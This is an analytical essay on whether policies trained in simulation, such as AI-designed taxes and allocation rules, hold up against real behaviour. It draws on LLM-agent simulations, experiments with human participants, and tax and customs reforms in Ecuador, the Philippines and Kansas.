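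The Shelter Check proposal would use language models to find tax loopholes more generally. A language model that reads the statute itself doesn't need a programmer to settle every ambiguity first, so it could suggest schemes that a coded version of the law excludes. But somebody has to check the model's argument that a scheme would work. A policy designer also needs to know how much revenue the scheme would cost at each tax rate. To train a tax policy against the scheme, the designer would have to add it to the simulator, with its costs and its effects on revenue, and retrain.

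### Language models as the simulated public

Another approach uses language models for the whole simulated population. They contain far more information about taxes than the AI Economist's workers, which start with none. Whether this makes them more likely to find ways around a policy depends on what the simulator does with their answers.

*LLM Economist* gives its simulated workers detailed biographies. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who runs a small technology company and feels that higher taxes punish success. A real person like this might ask an accountant about capital gains, but the model playing the worker has to answer with a number of weekly working hours between 0 and 100. The program multiplies those hours by the worker's skill to calculate income, then taxes all of it as ordinary income. Even if the model also explained how to take its pay as capital gains, the tax would stay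 the same.

These workers would also gain little from shifting income between periods, as workers in the AI Economist did. Their utility at each step depends on that step's after-tax income, and they have no savings to draw on when income is low. They may have learned that people defer income, but the simulator gives them little incentive to do it.

Free text does have an effect in two versions of the simulation. In one, each worker judges from its biography and taxes whether it is satisfied, and dissatisfaction lowers its utility. In the other, the workers elect the planner, and candidates write platforms to win votes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other as planner, while the third's utility ended up about 25 per cent lower. Nobody had programmed that alliance, and an elasticity of labour supply could not describe it. It arose because the simulator lets votes change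 the taxes. But whatever they reply, workers cannot hide or relabel income, and *LLM Economist* leaves richer actions, such as trade, to future work.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents more freedom. It simulates a social media platform whose policies determine which posts agents see. The agents can post, repost, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing, and they write their own posts. Other agents read and react to these posts, so new wording can have consequences the researchers didn't plan.

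Even when simulated users can invent responses, the simulator limits how they can get around a policy. One policy in *PolicySim* gives each user a probability that their posts will pass the platform's filter. Real users might respond to such a filter by misspelling sensitive words or opening a second account. Simulated users can misspell words, but this doesn't change their probability, which doesn't depend on what a post contains. They can't open a second account because it isn't on their list of actions. The simulator would therefore overstate how well such a filter works if real users could escape it in either way.

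The agents' training also discourages new responses. Huang and colleagues first train the language model to imitate what users did on real platforms. They then train it to prefer each recorded response to suggestions from the original model that differ from it in action or meaning. This should make the agents more realistic under the platforms' existing policies. But if the original model suggested something that users would start to do only under a new policy, this training would make that suggestion less likely.

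*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) makes a more general version of this criticism. Fine-tuned agents may not generalize well when conditions change, but researchers use simulations to study such changes. Li and Tao also argue that human behaviour often depends less on what other people say than on what institutions allow and reward. A simulator that consists mostly of conversation may be unable to represent a change in audit probability, for example, except as an instruction in the prompt.

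A designer could try to remove the limit on actions by using a second language model to generate the result of any proposed action. Li and Tao observe that many simulators already represent the state of the world and its rules as text, so the prompt in effect determines how the world changes. The entrepreneur could then propose taking her pay as shares, and the second model would calculate her tax. But if it applies a rate of 20 per cent where the law requires 40, the planner will learn to prevent a scheme that saves her much less in reality than in the simulation. The simulator would allow many more responses, but the designer would have less reason to trust their simulated effects.

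### Average people and honest agents

A simulated population also has to contain the kind of people who find loopholes. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Their example is a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 reproduced the most common human choices (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Giving agents different biographies doesn't solve this by itself, because they may still behave alike.

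Variation among simulated people matters for tax avoidance because a scheme can start with a few unusual people and spread to everyone else. Suppose that one taxpayer in 1,000 would think of relabelling income and then sell the idea to others. In a country of 10 million taxpayers, about 10,000 would think of it. In a simulation of 100 people who vary as much as real taxpayers, the chance that anyone thinks of it is about 10 per cent. If the simulated people vary less and are a tenth as likely to have unusual ideas, the chance is about 1 per cent. The simulation could then predict average working hours correctly but miss the response that matters most for revenue.

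Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 recent simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether simulated behaviour varied as much as people's does. Most of those that checked found less variation. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to qualitative patterns in group behaviour when variation is too low. A precise optimal tax rate would go beyond that. Li and Tao object that many studies rely on a few selected transcripts and say little about how much the results change from one run to the next.

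Language-model agents may also be too honest. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets in which participants rank their options, such as schools, and a central procedure assigns places. Under two of the procedures, language-model agents reported their true preferences substantially more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments. Applicants can't gain by lying under one of these, deferred acceptance, so the agents may have understood the rules better than people do. But the agents were also more truthful under the other, a modified version that aims for more efficient results and sometimes rewards lying. A designer who tested a mechanism only on such agents could underestimate how often people would try to manipulate it.

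This honesty seems to depend on the task. Bhattacharya's tax planner was also a language model, and it readily looked for ways to reduce tax because that was its assigned task. A designer could therefore find loopholes using agents instructed to exploit the policy, and estimate how many people would use them from data about real people. Low variation also matters less when searching for loopholes, since the designer can run the search many times and needs only one success. It remains a serious problem for revenue forecasts, which depend on how many taxpayers adopt a loophole and how quickly.

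Wu and colleagues note that very large action spaces can lead language-model agents to behave in invalid ways. So a designer who adds hundreds of legal and financial transactions to a simulator may find more real loopholes but also get more invalid behaviour.

### When taxpayers use the same models

A legislature can use language models to search a bill for loopholes and close them before passing it. Taxpayers and their advisers can then use the same models to search the final law. If both sides ran the same search, most of the loopholes the advisers found would already be closed. But the advisers will probably search for longer, because they make money from each successful scheme.

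Suppose a language model has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a particular loophole each time it searches. A legislature that runs 50 searches has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If advisers together run 5,000 searches, they have a more than 99 per cent chance. The legislature could run 5,000 searches too, since computing time is cheap compared with lost revenue, but it would then need lawyers to sort through thousands of suggestions, many of them wrong, before the bill comes to a vote. Advisers also have to check suggestions, but they can share the work and have years to do it.

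Language models can also make a known scheme cheaper. In the relabelling example, a rate just under 0.45 is safe only while relabelling costs 25 per cent of income. If software does most of the accountant's work and the cost drops to 5 per cent, everyone relabels and revenue falls from 0.334 to 0.173. The model family already included the scheme, but only at its cost before taxpayers had the software. Randomizing the cost during training would protect against this if the range extended down to 5 per cent, and a designer who has seen what language models can do has good reason to extend it that far.

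## Trials of simulation-trained policies on real people

A few researchers have designed policies using models of people and then tested them on real people. These trials can reveal responses that every simulation missed, because participants bring their own ideas. The likelihood of this depends on what participants are free to do and how much they gain by thinking of something new.

### A learned tax in an online game

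In the 2020 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues tested the AI Economist on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for short tasks. Groups of four collected wood and stone and built houses in a version of the simulated world. They played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez formula and the AI Economist's learned tax. Participants earned $5 plus a bonus that rose with their utility in the game, for an average total of $11.26 for about half an hour.

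In the first batch of 57 games, the learned tax did significantly better than no taxes on equality times productivity, and about as well as the Saez formula, which it had beaten by 16 per cent in that version's simulations. Some of that lead may have been lost because the simulated taxes could change every tax year, while the trial used one fixed schedule. In a second batch of 68 games, the learned tax scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives most weight to people with little money. It therefore worked reasonably well with people who had played no part in its training.

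Zheng and colleagues also had to adapt the game and the tax. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable. People produced less than the simulated workers, so few would have reached the upper tax brackets. The researchers therefore cut the brackets' income limits to a third, but a designer could find the right correction only by watching people play.

Unlike the simulated workers, the participants also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and found ways to trap people in corners. The simulated workers could have fenced off resources too, since nobody can walk through another player's house, but they had learned to spend their time on other things. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade partly explains the difference, because a worker who can trade may profit from a neighbour's output. Blocking was a new strategy that used the same set of actions,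 like the later attacks on KataGo, and it wasn't obviously a response to the tax.

Participants had little room to respond to the tax itself in new ways. A tax year lasted 30 seconds, and they were told not to communicate. The screen showed how many more houses would be profitable in the current tax year. This display made the results less variable but also steered people towards the calculation that the simulated workers make.

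Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 of the 125 games because the group produced less than 1,000 coins. They had seen lost connections and players who never moved, so some exclusions were necessary. But this threshold would also have excluded a group that stopped working because of a tax.

### Predicted and actual votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) built simulated players by training neural networks to imitate how much about 4,000 pilot participants contributed to a common fund in a game. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into the fund. One player always receives 10 coins a round, while the other three receive the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players. A reinforcement learner searched for the rule that would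 win the most votes from the trained networks.

The researchers recruited another 2,508 people, who played under the learned rule and one of three hand-written rules, then voted on which to play again for money. The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against a rule that returns each player's own contribution plus its growth, and about 54 per cent against a rule that pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. The learned rule resembles this last rule, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

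The table compares the learned rule's share of the vote, in per cent, with the share that the simulated players gave it.

| Coins for each of the other three players | Against equal shares | Against own contribution plus growth | Against fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Predicted 60.5, actual 56.8 | Predicted 60.6, actual 62.1 | Predicted 51.3, actual 43.5 |
| 4 | Predicted 61.7, actual 70.3 | Predicted 54.6, actual 66.6 | Predicted 51.0, actual 51.8 |
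| 6 | Predicted 64.4, actual 62.8 | Predicted 53.0, actual 58.3 | Predicted 51.6, actual 58.2 |
| 8 | Predicted 64.2, actual 68.8 | Predicted 52.3, actual 57.5 | Predicted 51.5, actual 51.1 |
| 10 | Predicted 67.5, actual 70.7 | Predicted 52.1, actual 59.9 | Predicted 51.9, actual 64.5 |

The simulated players correctly predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but they were much worse at predicting the margin, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. Some of this error is chance, since most of the results in the first two columns are based on about 150 votes each. Chance can't easily explain the errors in the last column, where each row is based on more than 300 votes. The predictions there hardly change with inequality, while the actual share ranges from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent.

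The model of how people vote was probably more at fault than the model of how they play. Simulated players voted only on how much each rule had paid them relative to the coins they received. This was also the most consistent predictor of real votes, but people's views on which rule was fairer or better for cooperation predicted their votes too. People cared about things that the simulation left out, rather than having found a loophole.

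Koster and colleagues also, in effect, tested parameter randomization. They trained a second rule on a family of simulated "rational" players, who adjust their contributions from round to round to increase their own return. The program drew each player's learning speed and initial generosity at random. When players received unequal amounts, this rule paid mainly the three poorer ones, who had three of the four votes. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 new participants, 57 per cent preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. The two rules did about equally well when everyone received 10 coins. Varying learning speed and generosity had evidently not prepared the second rule for how real people would react to unequal treatment.

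Networks with fixed rules gave the planner better guidance than players who re-optimize. This result may not count against Lucas, because he objected to estimating rules under one policy and applying them to another, and the pilot participants had played under many policies, including earlier versions of the learned rule.

### Collecting data under prototype policies

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a shared resource. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a manager offers parts of it to four players. Each player keeps some of the offer and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty. If everyone keeps 29 per cent of each offer, the pool lasts indefinitely, but each player can earn more by keeping more.

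The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups of four under each of four rules. Under a proportional rule, which bases each offer on what the player last returned, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds. None of those games ended with all four players active, because anyone who returned nothing never received another offer. Under the learned rule, 65 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, and 55 per cent of those ended with all four players active. The players' total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, which was the best hand-written rule, and were more equal.

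Koster and colleagues found that the predicted and observed distributions of earnings, inequality, active players and the life of the pool all overlapped closely. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers wrote a simple rule that favours people who return more until the pool is nearly full, then shares it almost equally. The simulated players had not been trained on any games under this rule, yet simulations with them correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the learned one. However, the rule was new only in a limited sense, because all its offers lay between equal and proportional division, and the training games had covered that whole range.

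Some of those training games were also played under prototypes of the learned planner. The first simulated players learned from more than 500 games, and people had played 234 games under the prototypes. The researchers later retrained the simulated players on 990 games, including some under the finished planner and the simple rule, and used them to train a new planner. Players earned more under the new planner than under the simple rule, whereas the old planner had matched the rule. The new data may have helped, but the second comparison also had twice as many groups and could detect a smaller difference.

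In the three-equation example, this is like trying several values of k on real investors before estimating how they respond. If the trials include values near 0.2, the economist no longer has to extrapolate from 0.8. This is a good answer to Lucas when a trial costs a few pounds per person, but a government would have to impose prototype taxes on its citizens to do the same. Testing similar policies first also means that the close predictions don't show how well the simulated players would have done without that data.

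### What the players could not do

In the pool game, people could choose how much to return, but they couldn't talk, punish one another or make agreements. Koster and colleagues left these options out to see whether the manager's offers alone could sustain cooperation. That made sense for their question, but it removed most of the ways people could have organized against the manager.

Players who learned that exclusions were short could still have profited by being selfish from time to time. When players returned too little, the learned rule usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Suppose that a player normally receives 50 a round and keeps 29 per cent, or about 14. Keeping the whole 50 and then missing two rounds earns more than cooperating for three rounds, which brings in 43. If the player misses three rounds, keeping the 50 earns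 less than cooperating for all four, which brings in 57.

Koster and colleagues' fourth experiment gave players more time to learn to exploit the new planner. Groups played three games in a row under it, averaging 27.5 rounds per game. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third, whereas they fell under the proportional rule. Large-scale exploitation would probably have drained the pool and reduced earnings. This is useful evidence that a policy can remain effective after players have done some learning, though these players had only about 80 rounds and one choice to make in each.

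Players also had to work out the learned planner's rule from experience, whereas taxpayers can read the tax code in advance. The instructions explained the hand-written rules but, for the learned planner, gave only its aim, which was to help all players make as much money as possible.

Koster and colleagues excluded every game in which a player dropped out, about 10 per cent of the total. Most of these players probably had poor connections or lost interest, but the exclusion means these trials can't measure whether a policy makes people leave. For a tax designer, people who leave the country or close their business can matter more than people who work slightly less.

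Small stakes also discourage people from inventing new tricks. In the tax game, the bonus was at most $10, so a trick that raised it by a fifth was worth no more than $2. A company that owes $10 million in tax could save $2 million by cutting its bill by a fifth, and could afford to pay lawyers for a year to find a way to do so.

### Paying people to game a rule

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave people more freedom and a direct reason to outwit the designer. Their 1,557 participants in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders there use similar apps to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly rewards instead. A typical offer was up to 1,000 shillings (roughly ten US dollars)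 if the app predicted from a participant's phone use that they had a high income. Participants could earn more by using their phones as a richer person would.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks they offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text message sent, and in others they offered no incentive to change anything. They assumed that changing a behaviour costs people more and more the further they move from their habits, which gives

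x = x₀ + β/c

where x₀ is a person's usual number of texts or calls in a week, β is the payment for each one, and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revised version of the study, puts c at 0.035 cents for texts sent and 0.48 cents for calls made. A payment of one cent each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls.

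Some people are much better at gaming the rule than others, so the number of texts becomes a worse guide to income. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the rule could subtract them. The robust method estimates how much each person would change their behaviour under every possible rule, then chooses the rule that would best predict income after those changes. That rule usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change.

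The trial compared this method with ordinary machine learning. The researchers assigned participants to a treatment each week, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments. Some participants saw only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. In the 2020 version, disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by an average of 23 per cent and of the robust rules by about 8 per cent. Later versions have more modest titles than "Manipulation-Proof", which fit the 8 per cent loss better, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, still described the rules as stable even when fully transparent.

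Some of the rules were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's incomes, and about the same for intelligence test scores, though it predicted their overall phone activity far better. The income results are therefore a fair test of whether a rule resists gaming, but not of whether a lender could rely on it.

In the 2026 appendix, the estimated model of behaviour predicts that disclosure raises the typical error for income from $3.57 to $3.88 under an ordinary rule, but only from $3.58 to $3.59 under the robust rule. For intelligence, it predicts almost no change under either rule. These figures are forecasts for revised rules, so comparing them with the losses of 23 and 8 per cent doesn't show how far people's responses exceeded the model's predictions.

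Even rough estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change were useful. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The answers implied that calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment found a ratio of almost 14. Yet the model predicts that a disclosed income rule based on these answers would have an error of $3.64, achieving about four fifths of the improvement from using the experimental estimates. For intelligence, the answers brought no improvement. A designer who already knows which behaviours people can manipulate may therefore gain a lot from accounting for manipulation, even with badly wrong parameters, which supports training on a model family in that case.

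Björkegren and colleagues also tried to anticipate methods that people would discover later. They held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. They compare this to hiring hackers to look for weaknesses in a computer system. It is one of the few attempts in these trials to reveal new responses before testing a policy.

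Estimating c doesn't require knowing which method people use. If participants get more calls by asking friends to ring them, the app records the extra calls, so the estimate reflects that method. Feldstein's elasticity likewise reflects avoidance that already appears in tax returns. Both estimates become unreliable when people find a better method. For example, if software that sends texts automatically lowered c to a hundredth of its measured value, a cent per text would produce about 2,900 extra texts instead of 29.

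Other tricks might not fit the equation. A participant could lend their phone to a richer relative for a week, which would change every recorded behaviour at once. When the researchers paid people for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, presumably to ask for the calls. The method can allow for such links between behaviours, but the estimates in the 2026 appendix set them to zero, so the model would add up the cost of changing each behaviour separately and greatly overestimate the cost of lending the phone.

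The app was on people's phones for about 16 weeks, and each challenge lasted less than a week. That is long enough to try out ideas, but perhaps too short for a trade in advice to develop. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score", so such a trade does develop around rules that stay in force. A participant in the trial could earn at most 1,000 shillings a week from a new trick, whereas selling the same trick to 100,000 borrowers for 100 shillings each would bring in 10 million.

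## How taxpayers, firms and economies responded to past policy changes

Three well-documented reforms of tax and customs policy, in Ecuador, the Philippines and Kansas, led to responses that a simple model of taxpayers would have missed. The reforms differed greatly in how much missing the response mattered and in how likely it was that a wider range of elasticities would have allowed for it.

### Firms that reported more revenue and more costs

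In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority compared the revenue that companies had declared with what their customers, banks and other sources had reported. It then sent almost 8,000 emails telling firms they had declared too little and asking them to amend their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied the replies in *Dodging the Taxman*. The returns covered past years, so firms could change what they reported but not what they had produced or sold.

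The study compares each firm's return before and after the email. It has no conventional control group, but firms that received no email almost never amended their old returns, so the comparison is convincing. Between 11 and 19 per cent of the notified firms filed an amendment, depending on the year. Firms that adjusted their revenue raised it by 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy in the two rounds where the email stated the authority's figure, and by 36 cents in the round where it did not.

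But these firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. They most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. The firms are unlikely to have been correcting honest mistakes, since 28 per cent of those notified had originally declared no revenue.

Companies in Ecuador had to give 15 per cent of their profits to employees and pay 25 per cent tax on the rest, so an extra dollar of profit should have brought the government about 21 cents. On average, the firms that amended their returns declared $86,036 more revenue and owed $1,851 more tax, or about 2 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

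A family of models that varied only the elasticity of income with respect to the tax rate would not have helped here, because the rate didn't change. Varying how much revenue firms hide at a given level of enforcement wouldn't have been enough either, since these firms did declare the revenue. The simulator would have had to include another line of the tax return besides revenue.

A designer could easily have thought to add that line, because any tax on profits lets firms deduct costs. Carrillo and colleagues give a model that predicts the response. It assumes that a firm runs a high risk of punishment if it declares less revenue than the authority knows about. Otherwise, the risk falls as reported profit rises relative to reported revenue. Suppose a firm has declared a profit of 10 on revenue of 100 and learns that the authority puts its revenue at 300. If it corrects only the revenue, its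 reported profit rises to 210. If it also adds costs of 192, its reported profit is 18, or 6 per cent of revenue instead of the original 10. Its risk of punishment is then slightly higher than before, but it pays tax on 18 rather than 210. The model was published with the results, so it wasn't a forecast, but a designer could have written it beforehand.

Most firms ignored the email, an even simpler response that probably cost the government more. If every firm notified about 2009 and 2010 had matched the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. For the firms that did amend their returns, the equivalent sum was about $23 million, but the emails actually brought in about $2 million. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice in person, which was expensive. A simulator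 in which firms always comply once they are caught would not have predicted that most would ignore the email.

### Importers who changed routes

In the Philippines, tighter enforcement may have reduced the duties the government collected. From late 1989 the country required private inspectors to check imports from nine Asian countries before shipment, to stop importers from understating their value. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders into small ones. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries with imports from everywhere else, which needed no inspection.

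Relative to the comparison group, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Factories in these zones could import materials without duty or inspection, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods reached the domestic market. Some of the shift may have been legal, for example if a manufacturer moved its factory into a zone.

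Yang explains the switch with a short model. An importer who owes duties of D and evades a share s of them gains

D · s − c · s² − F

where c measures how quickly the risks and other costs of evasion grow, and F is a fixed cost, such as setting up a company in a zone. The best share to evade is D/(2c), which yields a gain of D²/(4c) − F.

For example, suppose that D is 100. Splitting shipments has c = 100 and no fixed cost, while using a zone has c = 62.5 and a fixed cost of 20. The importer would gain 25 by splitting and 20 by using a zone, so they split shipments and evade half of the duties. The government then doubles c for splitting, which cuts the gain from splitting to 12.5. The importer moves to a zone and evades 80 per cent, so the duties collected fall from 50 to 20. A designer who had modelled only splitting would have expected evasion to fall to 25 per cent and duties to rise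 to 75.

In the model with one method, no value of c makes duties fall when enforcement tightens. A wider range of c would change only the size of the predicted improvement, so the designer needed to include the zones in the model. An importer with D = 50 would not find a zone worth the fixed cost and would respond as the simple model predicts. This fits the data, in which the shift to the zones was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes.

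Yang estimates that the stricter rule brought in $21.9 million in duties on small shipments and lost $33.3 million on goods that moved to the zones. The second figure is uncertain, and Yang can't rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. After inspection fees, the government lost about $37 million. The new inspections cost $28 million, more than the added duties on small shipments, so the reform would have lost money even if no importer had changed routes. A designer who had counted the fees could have rejected the policy without foreseeing the new behaviour.

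Officials can adapt too. *Displacing corruption* finds that after a tariff cut, firms paid customs officials 60 per cent less in bribes for help with evasion. But officials shifted towards extorting money from firms, which offset part of the improvement, and the average bribe per transaction rose by 70 per cent. A simulator that models only taxpayers cannot reproduce this response.

### Kansas's exemption for business income

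The reform closest to the relabelling example took effect in January 2013, when Kansas stopped taxing "pass-through" income, the profits of businesses whose owners pay tax on them as individuals. The state still taxed wages, at a top rate of 4.9 per cent, so a cleaner who became a contractor for the same employer would no longer owe state income tax on the same pay.

*The Impact of State Taxes on Pass-Through Businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2016) compares residents of Kansas with those of the four neighbouring states, using federal tax records from 2010 to 2014. The share of people reporting self-employment income rose by half a percentage point more in Kansas. Almost none of this increase came from businesses with expenses above $5,000, and more people switched from being a firm's employee to being its contractor.

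The exemption let a typical owner keep about 85 cents of each additional dollar instead of 80, an increase of 6.7 per cent. Among people who already had self-employment income before the reform, reported self-employment income rose by about 6 per cent in the first year and 7.5 per cent in the second, which implies elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1. The increase came from people who also earned wages, while those who had no wages to relabel as self-employment income showed no significant response.

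A designer who tested elasticities from 0.1 to 0.5 would have underestimated this response, while a range up to 1.2 would have included it. The higher value was not surprising, since Bradley Heim had estimated in 2010 that the elasticity of self-employment income was 0.9. But even the wider range would not have been enough to predict the lost tax. Kansas loses nothing when an owner reports $1,000 more business income because the business has grown, but it loses up to $49 when the owner has relabelled $1,000 of wages. The elasticity is the same in both cases, so the designer would also need to model where the income came from.

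Later research supports this reading. The published version of the study, *The impact of state taxes on pass-through businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2019), again finds more avoidance and little new economic activity. It also finds that people shifted effort from waged work to work that earned business income, so not all of the change was in how income was reported. *Pass-Through Entity Responses to Preferential Tax Rates* (DeBacker, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) compared Kansas with a weighted mixture of other states and found no effect on measures of activity, such as sales and investment, at partnerships and similar companies.

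The exemption seems to have had some real effects. The 2016 study found a small increase in the wages paid by some sole proprietors. TaxProf Blog's *Do Tax Cuts Ease Liquidity Constraints* (2026) reports on a recent study which found that the exemption temporarily cut firms' delays in paying their debts by a third.

Relabelling wages accounted for little of the revenue Kansas lost after its tax cut, although critics often cite the state as a warning about tax avoidance. Income tax revenue fell by about $496 million between 2012 and 2013, and the 2016 study attributes $8.6 million of this, or 1.7 per cent, to relabelling. Most of the initial loss probably came from the tax cut itself. *Pass-Through Taxation and Economic Outcomes*, a preprint with data up to 2017, finds that the drop in income tax revenue was large and persistent. The relabelling estimate covers only the first years, however,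 and firms may have found further ways to use the exemption later.

The table shows how much each new response changed the result. The middle column gives the researchers' estimates with that response removed and everything else unchanged.

| Reform | Change in revenue without the new response | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, firms that amended their returns | About +$23 million | About +$2 million |
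| Philippines, import duties before inspection fees | +$21.9 million | −$11.4 million |
| Kansas, personal income tax | −$487 million | −$496 million |

The new response removed most of the expected gain in Ecuador, turned a gain into a loss in the Philippines and made little difference in Kansas. One likely reason is that people stood to gain different amounts. Each dollar of false costs saved an Ecuadorian firm about 36 cents in tax and payments to employees, and each dollar of goods moved to a Philippine zone avoided about 18 cents in duty. Each dollar of relabelled wages saved a Kansan at most 5 cents in state tax. Three cases can't establish a rule, but a designer could compare potential savings in this way to decide which missing actions to look for first.

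### Do structural parameters stay fixed?

Macroeconomists look for parameters that should stay constant but don't, because they rarely observe a particular trick. Central banks now apply Lucas's remedy in large DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which derive behaviour from tastes and technology that policy is not expected to change. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) tested whether the parameters of one such model stayed constant in the United States.

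One study estimated a model on 184 quarters of data and allowed its parameters to drift, one at a time. The people in the model know about the drift and take it into account. The estimates show that the Federal Reserve responded more aggressively to inflation after Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. That is a change in policy, so it doesn't contradict the model. But the parameters that describe how firms and workers set prices and wages also drifted, with prices and wages more flexible when inflation was high.

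The model assumes Calvo pricing, in which a firm has the same chance of resetting its price in every period, however outdated the price has become. At 10 per cent inflation, a price left alone for a year falls much further behind than at 2 per cent, so firms have a good reason to change prices more often, but the model doesn't let them choose when to do it. The parameter may therefore drift because the model leaves out this choice.

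Parameter randomization would not add that action. Suppose firms have a 25 per cent chance of changing their price each quarter when inflation is low and a 50 per cent chance when it is high. A designer who draws the chance from 20 to 60 per cent includes both values. But the draws don't depend on the policy, so the designer tests policies that lead to low inflation and policies that lead to high inflation against the same mixture of firms. The family that varied h in the three-equation example had a similar problem.

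Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez also show how drift in parameter estimates can mislead. They describe an artificial economy in which young people work, old people live off their savings and everyone is equally patient. An economist studies it with a model of a single household that lives forever. When birth rates change, the economist's estimate of people's patience changes too, although nobody's patience has. A designer could widen the simulator's range for patience to cover all the estimates, but the simulator would still contain no separate generations, so it couldn't show how a pension reform affects the young and the old differently.

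Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, questions whether the pricing parameters drifted at all. The versions of the model that let these parameters move keep the central bank's rule fixed. If the rule really changed around 1979, the estimated pricing parameters may have moved to compensate. In the three-equation example, an economist who missed the fall in k from 0.8 to 0.2 would conclude that investors had changed and that g had dropped from 0.5 to 0.125.

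Cogley and Argia Sbordone found that Calvo pricing with constant parameters fits the American data well once the central bank's inflation target can drift. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a statistical model without its restrictions. It also implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months others found in records of individual prices. They found no compelling evidence that the pricing parameters changed. Cogley still treats the question as open, because the two models differ in several other ways and letting policy and pricing parameters drift together was too demanding for the methods of the time.

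This evidence doesn't settle whether firms changed their behaviour in a way that Calvo pricing can't describe. The close match with individual prices is a good argument for using the simpler model within the range of policies the United States had tried, but it gives less assurance about policies outside that range. Cogley points out that if a model is only an approximation, all its parameters may shift after a change of policy, including those that describe tastes and technology. In his view, the most one can hope for is that they don't shift too much.

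### Why studies disagree about visible shifts

Tests of the Lucas critique usually check whether an estimated relation changed when policy did. Their results differ, and one reason is a lack of data. Suppose the economist in the three-equation example has 184 quarters of data, policy changes exactly halfway through, and other factors make investment fluctuate by as much as the subsidy does. The standard error of the difference between the estimates of h from before and after the change is then about 0.15.

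If the government lowers k from 0.8 to 0.6, h falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level would detect this only about one time in ten. If k instead fell to 0.2, the test would detect the change in h about half the time. In both cases Lucas is right and investors adjust fully, yet most studies of the smaller change would report a stable relation. A finding of stability may therefore mean that people didn't respond, or that the policy changed too little for the test to detect their response.

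For a modest change in policy, the difference may not matter much. An economist who still uses 0.4 when the true value is 0.3 overestimates the response by a third, which many governments would tolerate. But a policy designer that searches over thousands of tax schedules may choose one far from any in the historical record. Evidence that past reforms left estimated relations unchanged doesn't justify using those relations for such a schedule.

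Studies can also disagree because they test different things. A relation such as h can shift while tastes stay the same, as Lucas predicted. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez review statistical studies that forecast several economic variables from their own past values. Most of these studies find changes over time, but researchers dispute whether the relations between the variables changed or only the size of the shocks. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge that their own estimates have the same problem. Their model assumes that shocks have a constant size, so a period of unusually large shocks could look like a change in behaviour.

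### Which reforms get studied

These cases do not show that most reforms provoke a response outside the designer's model, because a reform that backfires makes a better paper than one that works roughly as planned. Suppose 10 of 100 reforms lead to an important new response. If researchers write about 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, nearly half of the published cases will involve a new response, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

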